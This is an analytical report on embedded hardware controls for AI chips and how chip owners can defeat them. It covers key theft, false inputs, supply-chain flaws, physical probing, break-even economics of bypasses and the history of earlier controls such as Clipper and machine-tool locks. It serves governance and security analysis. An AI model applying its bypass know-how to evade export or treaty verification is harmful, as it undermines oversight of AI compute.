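# The Reliability of Technology-Based Verification Against Determined Adversaries

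## What is an embedded control, and what does it mean to bypass one?

An embedded control is a hardware or software mechanism inside a product that limits the product's use, or reports on it, after the product leaves its maker. Phones locked to one network and printers that work only with their maker's cartridges have such controls. Embedded controls have drawn new attention since 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Legislators want to know where the exported chips end up. Some researchers hope similar mechanisms could later help states check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI.

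Both uses run into the same difficulty. Suppose an American company lawfully sells an AI chip to a data centre in Malaysia, on condition that the chip reports its location. The owner wants to move it to Shenzhen, which American rules forbid. Everything the seller then learns from the chip comes from the owner's building, over the owner's network. The researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced a system of 72 restricted chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to its shipments to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Reporters had identified the chips from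 serial numbers in Chinese documents.

In arms control, the party that holds the controlled item is called the host, and the party that needs convincing is called the inspector. A bypass is any way to put the item to a forbidden use, or to obtain a false report of compliance, despite the control.

### Reporting, limiting and disabling

Embedded controls do three jobs. Some report where a chip is, what software it is running, or how much computing it has done. Some block one particular function but let the device otherwise work. Others disable the device altogether.

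NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI chips, already offers a reporting control. Data centre operators who use its Fleet Intelligence service install a small program that sends NVIDIA readings on their chips' health and configuration. The location feature estimates a chip's position from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's pre-release report, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. When NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, it described the service as opt-in and read-only and said that its chips contain no kill switches. A year later the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, and the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI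 GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that the tool remained voluntary for other customers and that NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from everyone who installed it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a licensing scheme for limiting how much a chip can be used. Each licence unlocks a fixed amount of computing, and meters on the chip count the work done. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new licence. Intel sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock certain functions of a processor. A different limit would cap how many other chips a chip can exchange data with. This would restrict the training of the largest models, which takes many chips joined by fast links.

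*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a control that can disable a chip. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), thousands of small circuit blocks are spread across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential logic and periodically needs a new authorisation. Without one, the blocks halt their logic and the chip stops working. Ansari judged in April 2026 that off-switches of this kind still needed research and development, while software-based location checks were a near-term prospect.

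Reporting and licensing controls differ most when contact is lost. A chip with only a reporting control keeps computing after its owner disconnects it from the internet, and the inspector has to work out why the reports stopped. A chip that needs a new licence every month stops when its current one expires. But if the owner has defeated the meter on a licensed chip, there may be no missed report to alert the inspector.

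American legislators have mostly proposed controls that report on a chip rather than disable it. Huizenga's (2026) chip security text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, expressly does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a device from working outside a permitted area. It also counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism", so the legal term covers more than embedded controls. Representative Bill Foster plans to go further with a bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

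### The owner as adversary

Most computer security assumes that a machine's owner is on the defender's side. An outside hacker has to get in over a network, and a clumsy attempt may set off an alarm. The owner installs security updates and calls for help when something looks wrong. O'Gara and colleagues observe that work on chip security has mostly aimed to protect users' secrets from such outsiders, whereas controls that monitor a chip's use have to account for attacks by the users themselves.

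An owner who wants an embedded control to fail has physical possession of the device. The owner controls its power, temperature and network connection, and decides whether to install an update that fixes a known vulnerability. The owner also has plenty of time. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for about three years, so a weakness found in the second year is still useful. The owner can work in private, where even a hundred failed attempts raise no suspicion. A company that has bought thousands of chips can ruin some of them for practice, then use what it has learned on the rest. The equipment is also getting cheaper, because the microscopes and ion beams that chip makers use to find manufacturing faults can also be used to inspect and alter a finished chip.

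Existing protections do not work well against this threat. NVIDIA designed the security features of its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, for cloud computing, where customers who distrust each other share machines. Ansari cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that these features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

The owner also needs the chips to work at full speed afterwards, which rules out crude methods, and a few unlocked chips are of little use to someone who needs a large cluster. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore aims mainly to stop a secret project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. A state that attacks openly is harder to stop, and the paper includes it only as the "ambitious" threat model.

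### Keys, signatures and seals

The chip's answer is useful to the inspector only if the owner cannot forge it. The usual protection is a secret key, a long random number stored inside the chip. The secret key has a matching public key, which anyone may know. The chip uses the secret key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from a holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered the message since.

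The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds this key and on which the chip's other security claims depend. It also protects the firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its basic functions. An owner who could replace the firmware could make the chip report almost anything. NVIDIA fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, and at start-up the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, a process called secure boot.

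Attestation combines these pieces into a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. In the procedure NVIDIA describes for Fleet Intelligence, the installed program collects measurements from the chip, which signs them with its own certificates. An NVIDIA service then compares the measurements with the values expected for that firmware version and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Proposals for stronger attestation often rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected area in many processors that is meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's own operator.

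A valid attestation shows that something holding the right key signed the statement, but not where the signer is. To verify location, the inspector also needs a physical constraint, usually the speed of light. In delay-based (or ping-based) location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so an exchange between a server in one city and a chip in the other takes at least about 17 milliseconds. A faster answer means the chip is less than 2,500 kilometres from the server, provided the key has stayed inside the chip.

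The arrangement thus depends on keeping the owner out of the chip, or at least on learning of a break-in. Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, as thick steel does for a safe. Tamper evidence leaves a trace of interference, such as the broken seal on a medicine bottle, but does not prevent it. Tamper response makes the device erase its secrets or disable itself when it detects an intrusion. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the means to defeat, which is a much stronger claim than tamper resistance. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, and an electronic response may fail if the device has no power, for instance in a shipping crate.

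### The routes around a control

The most obvious way to bypass an embedded control is to break its mechanism, by exploiting a flaw in its software or altering its circuits. Designers can make this harder. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests placing the security transistors beside the logic they control, so that anyone who tries to remove them risks wrecking the chip.

Feeding a control false inputs is often easier than tampering with the control itself. A location check can work as designed and still give a wrong answer if someone has tampered with the server's clock, or if an unusually fast private line makes a distant chip seem near. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a slow response is less of a worry, because a regulator can treat any chip that fails to prove its location as suspect. Human inspectors can be deceived in the same way. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI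 Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers set out non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China.

Stealing or misusing keys is more serious, because everything the inspector sees will look correct. If the owner can copy the secret key from the chip bound for Shenzhen to a second device in Malaysia, that device can answer every challenge on time. A related abuse is to use one licence many times. To prevent this, O'Gara and colleagues describe numbering the licences and tying each one to a single chip.

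An attacker with enough access to the supply chain can add a weakness to a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because altering thousands of finished chips one at a time is impractical, while a flaw added earlier affects a whole production run. Suppliers are also under suspicion. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as back doors for the United States, which NVIDIA denies. Under a treaty, each side would have reason to fear a hidden switch, a secret feature that makes equipment work correctly in tests but give false results in use.

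An owner can keep a device offline without any skill, by not installing the reporting program or by disconnecting the machine. A missing report is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because some careful operators isolate their data centres from the internet for security, and because chips in transit or in a warehouse cannot report. Going offline does not get around a licence that expires, though, because the licence still runs out.

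Finally, the owner can avoid the control. Shilov reports in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* that in 2025 four travellers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, for use on 300 servers their employer had rented in a Malaysian data centre. A perfect location control on those servers would have correctly reported that they were in Malaysia. Whether such renting counts as a bypass depends on what the rule forbids. Renting doesn't break a rule against moving chips to China, but if the aim is to deny Chinese companies the computing power, the control has failed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes renting abroad as a growing workaround, and a bill before Congress would let the Commerce Department regulate it.

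Buying a product without the control has much the same effect as bypassing it. Large numbers of AI chips without such mechanisms are already in use, and inspectors may not know where they are. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

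### Prevented, detected or undetected

An attempted bypass has three possible outcomes: the control prevents it, it succeeds but the inspector finds out, or it succeeds and the inspector still believes that the host has kept the rules.

An export agency wants to reduce the number of chips reaching prohibited users, and it can tolerate some leakage. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if evasion is possible, as long as it makes evasion more costly. Prevention is the best outcome because a location report showing a chip in Shenzhen doesn't bring it back or stop it from running. Detection still helps with later shipments, since the agency can prosecute the smuggler and the supplier can cut off the customer, as Gigabyte said it would do if its Malaysian buyer had broken their agreement. If a bypass goes undetected, the agency loses control of the chips involved and the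 smuggling channel stays open, but the harm is limited if the numbers are small.

Under a treaty, each side holds back partly because it believes the other is doing the same. A state that trusts false reports may be worse off than one that receives none, because the second state would at least have taken precautions. Undetected cheating is therefore the main danger, though its scale matters. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and ask whether the unmonitored chips could together exceed it. If a control fails silently on 1 per cent of 100,000 chips, an export agency has still kept track of 99,000, but a treaty partner has to consider what the other side could do with the remaining 1,000.

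Detection, however, is more useful to a treaty partner than to an export agency. A state that discovers a violation early enough can demand an inspection or drop its own restraint, even if the control no longer works. Ansari therefore prefers tamper evidence to absolute tamper-proofing as the standard for treaties, on the model of international nuclear inspections. A seal that anyone can break but nobody can restore would suit a treaty well, because inspectors have a right to return and examine it. It would do little for an export agency, which has no right to send anyone to examine a chip in Shenzhen.

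## How do engineers measure resistance to a determined attacker?

A seal or a locked chip will stop some owners but not others, so engineers usually describe a device's resistance by the kind of attacker it can withstand. Banks and governments developed the main scales for smart cards, payment terminals and the sealed modules that hold encryption keys. These scales mostly rate the effort needed to defeat one device. An owner of 10,000 AI chips also needs to know how much of that effort each additional chip will require.

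### Attacker classes and certificates

In 1991 four IBM engineers, Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens, sorted attackers into three classes in *Transaction Security System*, a paper on protecting banking equipment. Class I attackers are clever outsiders who know little about the system, have only moderately good equipment and tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialist training and access to laboratory instruments. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, use the best tools available and recruit insiders. An AI company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips belongs in Class III.

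The US standard FIPS 140-3 grades devices rather than attackers, with four levels for modules that store keys and perform encryption. Level 1 requires production-grade parts but no special physical protection. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal or coating. Level 3 adds a strong enclosure and circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover. Level 4 requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

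Evaluators using Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, score an attack by adding points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the device, and equipment it requires. In the general method (version 3.1), a total below 10 means that an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed, 14 to 19 means that the attack requires "moderate" potential, and 25 or more means that it is beyond an attacker with "high" potential.

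Take a hypothetical attack in which one expert, working from public documents with specialised equipment, needs two months to extract a key. The score depends heavily on who holds the device:

| Factor | Possible points | Outsider with difficult access | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 to 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 to 10 | 10 | 0 |
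| Equipment | 0 to 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 27 | 17 |

The same device's rating falls from "beyond high" to "moderate" because the attacker owns it. A buyer who wants to use a rated product as an embedded control therefore has to check what access the evaluators assumed the attacker would have.

For smart cards, evaluators use a variant that scores each attack twice. The identification score measures the work of finding the attack and making it succeed once, and the exploitation score measures the work of repeating it on another card using the known method. The separate scores come close to what an arms inspector or export agency needs to know, but the evaluators then add them, so a card that is hard to crack the first time and easy to crack again can end up with the same total as one that takes moderate effort every time.

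A certificate records that an approved laboratory tested one version of a product, in one configuration, against a stated list of requirements or attacks. It does not cover software that runs on the product but is outside the tested boundary. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University obtained keys from an IBM 4758, a module certified at the top level of an earlier FIPS standard. They used a flaw in the banking software running on the module and did not breach the certified hardware.

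Laboratories can also miss flaws. Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab showed in *EUCLEAK* (2024) that a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. Exploiting it required physical possession of the device and roughly €10,000 of equipment. Yubico, whose security keys used the library, replaced it in new models but could not update the keys it had already sold.

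### Ansari's three tiers

Nobody has yet certified an AI chip's embedded controls as resistant to attack by the chip's buyers, so the standards for these chips are only proposals. Ansari divides the likely attackers into three tiers and proposes a different standard for the third.

The first tier consists of commercial actors who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mainly through software, for example by changing firmware where the start-up checks are weak, disguising one kind of computation as another, or exploiting mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. He thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, can in principle deal with these attacks.

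The second tier is well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries, which can afford physical attacks on selected chips. They can use equipment sold on the open market to infer secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or to disturb its voltage so that a check goes wrong. Ansari's standard for the first two tiers is that bypassing the control should cost more than obeying the rule.

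States are in the third tier and have access to semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, where specialists can open a chip, probe it, alter its circuits and reconstruct its design. Ansari does not expect a chip to withstand this, but he asks that the attack leave evidence for an inspector to find, either in the chip or as a discrepancy in a register of chips.

The tiers mix attackers' motives with their means. A large AI developer is a commercial actor, but it could hire a failure-analysis laboratory more easily than most criminal groups could. O'Gara and colleagues note that each frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they want anti-tamper techniques that hold against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. A company that uses only software attacks probably does so because it could lose customers and face legal action, so its technical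 ability is a poor guide to which attacks it will try.

Ansari claims that physical attacks by states "do not scale" but gives no cost per chip. Testing this claim requires separating an attacker's one-time costs from the per-chip costs.

### When a bypass pays for itself

A class break is an attack that, once developed, works on every device of the same design with little extra effort. A typical cause is a flaw in licence-checking software. In a per-unit attack, most of the work must be repeated for each device, as when a technician has to open every chip under a microscope. Most real attacks combine features of both.

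Call the one-time cost of developing a bypass F, the further cost of applying it to one chip c, and the value of one bypassed chip to the attacker v. The value might be the difference between what a restricted chip fetches in Shenzhen and what the smuggler paid for it in Malaysia. An attacker with n chips gains n(v − c) and has spent F, so the bypass pays when

n > F / (v − c).

If the fixed cost (F) is $5 million, the cost per chip (c) is $2,000 and the value per chip (v) is $10,000, the attacker gains $8,000 per chip before fixed costs and breaks even at 625 chips. A 5 per cent chance, for each chip, of losing $100,000 in fines, seized equipment and lost business adds an expected loss of $5,000 per chip. That reduces the margin to $3,000 and raises the break-even point to about 1,667 chips. The table varies these illustrative figures one at a time.

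| Case | F | c | Expected loss per chip | Break-even (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5 million | $2,000 | none | 625 |
| 5% chance of losing $100,000 | $5 million | $2,000 | $5,000 | 1,667 |
| Development costs ten times as much | $50 million | $2,000 | none | 6,250 |
| Development costs a tenth as much | $0.5 million | $2,000 | none | 63 |
| Each chip takes more work | $5 million | $9,000 | none | 5,000 |
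| Each chip costs more than it yields | $5 million | $12,000 | none | never |

Making the bypass harder to develop raises the break-even point in proportion, but an attacker with enough chips can still exceed it. Once c exceeds v, the attacker loses money on every chip, regardless of the number of chips. Penalties have the same effect: with the starting figures, an 8 per cent chance of losing $100,000 cancels the whole margin. A designer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer defences that the attacker must overcome again on each chip, and an export agency can achieve a similar result by modestly raising the detection rate.

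The n in the formula counts every chip the bypass will ever be used on, whoever owns it. A bypass for a popular design would have buyers, and a group that develops a class break can sell it, as phone-unlocking services do, so no single customer needs 625 chips.

The longer a bypass takes to develop, the less an attacker gains from it. If a chip earns its $10,000 evenly over the three years of service that O'Gara and colleagues assume, a bypass that takes 18 months to develop leaves only $5,000 per chip to gain. The break-even point then rises to 1,667 chips, even with no risk of punishment. The attacker avoids much of this loss if the bypass also works on the next generation of chips.

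The formula is least reliable for states, because v need not be a market price. The $1 billion secret project in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* could spend $100,000 on each of its 10,000 chips. At that value, the starting case breaks even at 51 chips. Even an attack that cost $500 million to develop would break even at about 5,100 chips, roughly half of what the project needs. A state may also accept a loss for a strategic advantage, or turn down a profitable bypass because the first detection would expose the whole programme. But v still has a ceiling, because no state will pay more for a bypass than the same computing power would cost through servers rented abroad or chips without the control.

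The other weak point is the assumption that c is constant. Suppose each chip holds its own key and extracting one costs $12,000, which is too much for the bypass ever to be profitable. If the key the manufacturer uses to certify all its chips then leaks, the attacker can produce a convincing false identity for any of them at, say, $100 each. The per-unit attack has become a class break, and with F still at $5 million, it is profitable from about 505 chips.

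### Do physical attacks by states scale?

Cost alone does not support Ansari's claim. If altering one chip cost $20,000, altering 10,000 would cost $200 million, a fifth of the secret project's budget. Speed is more of an obstacle. At one chip per machine per day, a laboratory would need 27 machines for a year, plus spare chips to replace those its technicians ruined. That is a large effort, but an industrial state could manage it.

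Some designs are much harder to treat one chip at a time. Ansari describes the proposal for embedded off-switches as using up to 10,000 separate security blocks per chip. At that maximum, an attacker who spent one minute on each block would need a week to treat a single chip. Ten thousand chips would occupy about 190 machines for a year, and a slip on any one block could ruin a chip. Ansari is probably right about controls spread out like this.

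But a state doesn't always have to treat every chip. It can take a few dozen apart, learn how the control works, and look for a flaw it can exploit in the rest through software. The laboratory work then counts toward F, and c may be close to zero. How much the attacker can learn from a few samples depends on what the chip holds. The off-switch blocks check licences with a public key, so they hold no key that would let a thief issue new licences. A chip that signs reports about its location contains a secret key, and extracting it compromises only that chip if every chip has its own key, or the whole product line if they share one.

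Ansari's claim therefore holds for alterations that an attacker has to repeat on each chip, but it has little bearing on physical analysis used to find a class break. His exception, a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, is likewise expensive to arrange but then costs almost nothing per chip.

### What AI does to the cost of an attack

Much of F is scarce specialists' time, and AI systems began to replace some of it in 2026. In September, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria showed how to forge signatures made with RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method, without recovering the secret key. With a 1,024-bit key, now considered obsolete, the forgery took the equivalent of one processor core running for 1,380 years. The team wrote its code without AI, and team member Nadia Heninger expected that AI and graphics processors would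 almost certainly cut the cost further, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

Google DeepMind confirmed this within weeks. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that two of the company's AI agents repeated the computation on the same key in 391 core-years. At an assumed price of 3 US cents per core-hour, the computing bill falls from about $360,000 to about $100,000. Most of the saving came from better code and organisation, not new mathematics. The change in labour was larger. The agents wrote some 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own errors in under four days, whereas the original experiment took five months.

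The attacker must first get the signing device to sign about four billion chosen inputs, a condition that matters for embedded controls. An online service would probably notice and block the attempt, but Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* points out that the target can also be a standalone device, and the September team worked on commercial key-storage modules. An attacker who owns the device can send requests without anyone blocking them. At 1,000 signatures a second, the device would answer all four billion in 46 days. DeepMind's agents used a simulated signer. Antipov notes that the attack doesn't apply to a device that computes the digest of each message itself before signing.

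Even where the attack works, one chip's key costs $100,000, ten times the value of a bypassed chip in the starting case, so it would be worth paying for only if it opens many devices. The same is true of DeepMind's second finding, a cheaper way to recover secret keys by factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk. Antipov describes a shared preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, after which each further key takes about a thirtieth as much. The preparation is F and the work for each further key is c, an unusually clean split. Breaking a single key takes an estimated 500,000 core-years or more, so at 3 cents per core-hour the preparation would cost at least $130 million and each further key more than $4 million. Nobody has yet implemented the method, and the saving comes from a mathematical model. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) measures the thirtyfold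 gain against earlier techniques, so the saving over breaking keys one by one may differ. Neither result supports that article's headline, which says the encryption was broken "in seconds". *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

Anthropic's work on HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, shows how much it can cost to find a weakness. Experts had examined HAWK for more than two years. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a better attack in 60 hours for about $100,000 in computing fees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The researcher who supervised it did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. No system in use depended on HAWK. The US standards institute NIST later dropped it from consideration,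 as ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* notes.

This kind of change can lower Common Criteria scores. In the earlier example, the owner's attack scored 17 because it took an expert two months. If an AI system let a merely proficient person do the same work in a week, the time score would fall from 7 to 1 and the expertise score from 6 to 3. The total would then be 8, within reach of an attacker with basic potential, even though the device and its certificate had not changed.

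So far the evidence is about mathematics and software. AI has done less to reduce work that needs a microscope, a supply of sample chips and a skilled operator, and it doesn't always find a faster method. *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, in The Business Times, reports that an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA key, which took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips and yielded no faster method. For embedded controls, F will probably fall faster than c, especially for class breaks that start from a software flaw. Cutting F from $5 million to $500,000 lowers the break-even point in the starting case from 625 chips to 63. Physical defences that raise the attacker's cost for each chip should stay useful for longer.

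### Devices that stay in service for ten years

Manufacturers can use the same AI tools as attackers to find flaws before a product ships. After that they are at a disadvantage, because a device's owner may not want it repaired and some parts of a chip can't be changed. Retiring an AI chip after three years limits the damage. A sealed sensor or key-storage module installed under a treaty might stay in place for ten years, while a FIPS certificate normally stays active for only five. Throughout those ten years, attackers can apply new methods to an old design.

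On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency, which oversees cryptography for US national security systems, told operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. It warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that buying equipment without the new protections could lead to costly hardware replacement, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). The same day, the agency and two other federal bodies confirmed that American AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports, but they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

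Controls embedded in hardware could outlast NIST's support for the cryptography they use. NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography by 2030, according to ACS, so a device installed in 2026 for ten years would spend more than half its life using methods that NIST advises against. The proposed off-switch blocks check their licences with elliptic-curve signatures, against public keys written permanently into the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, a closely related use of these blocks, and another four years for it to spread widely. Counting from the end of 2026, that would put widespread use between 2032 and 2034. The blocks would need a different signature method before then, but post-quantum signatures are larger and harder to check, which is a problem in a block of about 40,000 transistors.

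A designer also cannot assume that today's replacement will stay secure. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack works only for keys far larger than anyone uses, but the company said it had lowered its long-term confidence in both standards. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* reproduces a statement in which a review group of more than 20 cryptographers recommended combining methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can replace any one of them. The NSA's list of actions includes leaving spare memory and processing power for later algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

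Permanent keys and algorithms in an embedded control prevent the owner from substituting others, but they also prevent the manufacturer from repairing a flaw. If the root of trust accepts updates, the key that authorises them becomes the most valuable one in the system, because anyone who steals it can rewrite the control on every device at once.

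## How long did earlier embedded controls hold?

Since at least the early 1960s, governments and manufacturers have built controls into equipment that other people hold. Some of these controls lasted a few weeks. The protection on one games console lasted 12 years, and nobody is publicly known to have defeated the locks on American nuclear weapons. Durations in the table run from a product's release to the first publicly known bypass.

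| Control | What it did | Who wanted it gone | How long it held | What failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation locks on machine tools | Stop a machine that someone has moved | Arms makers under sanctions | Unknown; a Russian firm offered removal by 2024 | Mainly checks on buyers | Makers fitted more locks |
| Frame-rate cap on thermal cameras | Keeps video at 9 frames a second or fewer | Armed forces without export licences | No well-documented break | Buyers found other suppliers | Cap remains |
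| Satellite-navigation limits | Block position readings at missile-like speeds and heights | Missile builders, balloonists | Still present in many receivers | Engineers built receivers without them | Limits remain |
| Clipper chip | Let US investigators decrypt calls | Users who wanted privacy | 14 months | Message format | Government abandoned it |
| NVIDIA's mining limiter | Halved the speed of Ethereum mining | Miners | 3 weeks; 12 months after a revision | NVIDIA's own driver, then software | Ethereum mining ended |
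| Pay-television cards | Unlocked channels the viewer had paid for | Viewers and pirates | Months to years per generation | Hardware, software, shared keys | New cards |
| PlayStation 3 | Blocked unapproved software | Hobbyists and pirates | 4 years | Signing key | Lawsuits and updates |
| Nintendo Switch | Same | Same | About a year | Permanent start-up code | Corrected chips in new units |
| PlayStation 5 | Same | Same | About 2 years | Software, repeatedly | Frequent updates |
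| Nintendo Switch 2 | Same | Same | 16 months, partial bypass | Software | Vulnerable app left the shop |
| Xbox One | Same | Same | 12 years | Permanent start-up code | No repair for the 2013 model |
| Locks on US nuclear weapons | Prevent unauthorised use | Thieves, rogue commanders, allies | No known defeat | Nothing known | Several redesigns |

### Machine tools, cameras and navigation receivers

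The most precise machine tools can cut parts for missiles and nuclear equipment, so many countries restrict their export. Some Japanese machines have a relocation lock. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that the machine will not operate after it is moved or shaken beyond a set limit. The owner has to contact the maker's service office before relocating it. DMG Mori, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, says it equips all its machines with GPS-based devices that detect relocation.

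Western machines have nevertheless reached arms factories. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 of them at 160 Russian weapons plants, according to StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025). An analysis of more than 900 tender and contract documents, described in Nikkei's *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*, showed that China's main nuclear laboratory had bought many such tools. Products from DMG Mori and other companies may have ended up there, according to Table.Media's *German machines in China’s nuclear program* (2023).

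These finds are weak evidence against the locks. About 80 per cent of the machines in Russia probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of 2022. That leaves roughly 280 later arrivals, an unknown number of which had a lock. In a statement on the Russian trade, DMG Mori (2024) said it could not rule out illegal deliveries by third parties and was installing more devices against unauthorised relocation.

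In 2024, a Russian dealer explained the process in more detail to a reporter posing as a customer. The dealer would tell the manufacturer that the buyer was in a neighbouring country. If the manufacturer believed this and the machine had no tracker, the sale went ahead. If the machine had a tracker, the dealer told ordinary customers that delivery was impossible. The dealer said very rich customers had found technicians to disable the trackers, and another firm offered to do so for 500,000 to 1 million roubles, then about $5,600 to $11,200.

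So the trackers turned some buyers away. But an advanced machine tool can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and if the firm could deliver what it offered, removing the tracker would add only a few per cent to the price. An arms factory would readily pay that. The main protection was probably that competent technicians were hard to find, and they would become easier to find as the trade grew.

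Other buyers bypassed the locks through the supply chain. The Kyiv Independent reports that a Japanese inquiry found that more than 300 Tsugami precision machines had gone missing after being sold to seven Chinese companies. According to StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling*, Siemens and Fanuc control systems reach Russian arms makers inside machines built by Chinese manufacturers. Relocation locks on finished Western machines do not restrict Western controllers that are sold separately.

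Thermal cameras have a cruder control. Under the export list that the United States shares with its allies, many cameras avoid the stricter licensing rules if they record no more than 9 frames a second. A camera that slow can still find heat leaking from a house, but it is harder to follow a fast-moving target with it. The list also exempts certain cameras built into cars if a mechanism disables them when they are removed.

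The best-known hack of a thermal camera removed a commercial limit. In 2013 hobbyists discovered that FLIR's E4, which cost about $1,000, had the same sensor as a model costing several times as much, and they unlocked its full resolution through software within months of the camera's release. No comparable break of the frame-rate cap is publicly known. Buyers also have less reason to attempt one now that Chinese manufacturers sell compact cameras that run at 25 frames a second.

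Limits on satellite-navigation receivers date from Cold War export rules meant to keep the receivers out of ballistic missiles. Many civilian models stop giving a position above about 18,000 metres or 1,000 knots (515 metres a second). Some cut out only above both limits, while others cut out above either and so fail on research balloons drifting slowly at 30,000 metres. A missile builder can make a receiver without the limits, because the format of the civilian signals is public and even hobbyists have built their own. The limits keep a convenient part from people who can't build a substitute, but few states with a missile programme lack that skill.

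### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of a copy. With every call, the chip sent an escrow field, a block of data that investigators could use to identify the chip and then, with both halves of its key, recover the key for that call. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call if the field failed a check.

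Clipper's designers had prepared for physical attack. The computer scientists Anderson and Kuhn (1996) report in *Tamper Resistance* that the manufacturer wrote the secret algorithm and each chip's key into the chip after fabrication, using links that are hard to see under a microscope. The chip's surface also carried oscillators to confuse anyone measuring its electromagnetic emissions. Even so, a source they considered reliable told them that at least one American chip maker had reverse-engineered Clipper shortly after its launch.

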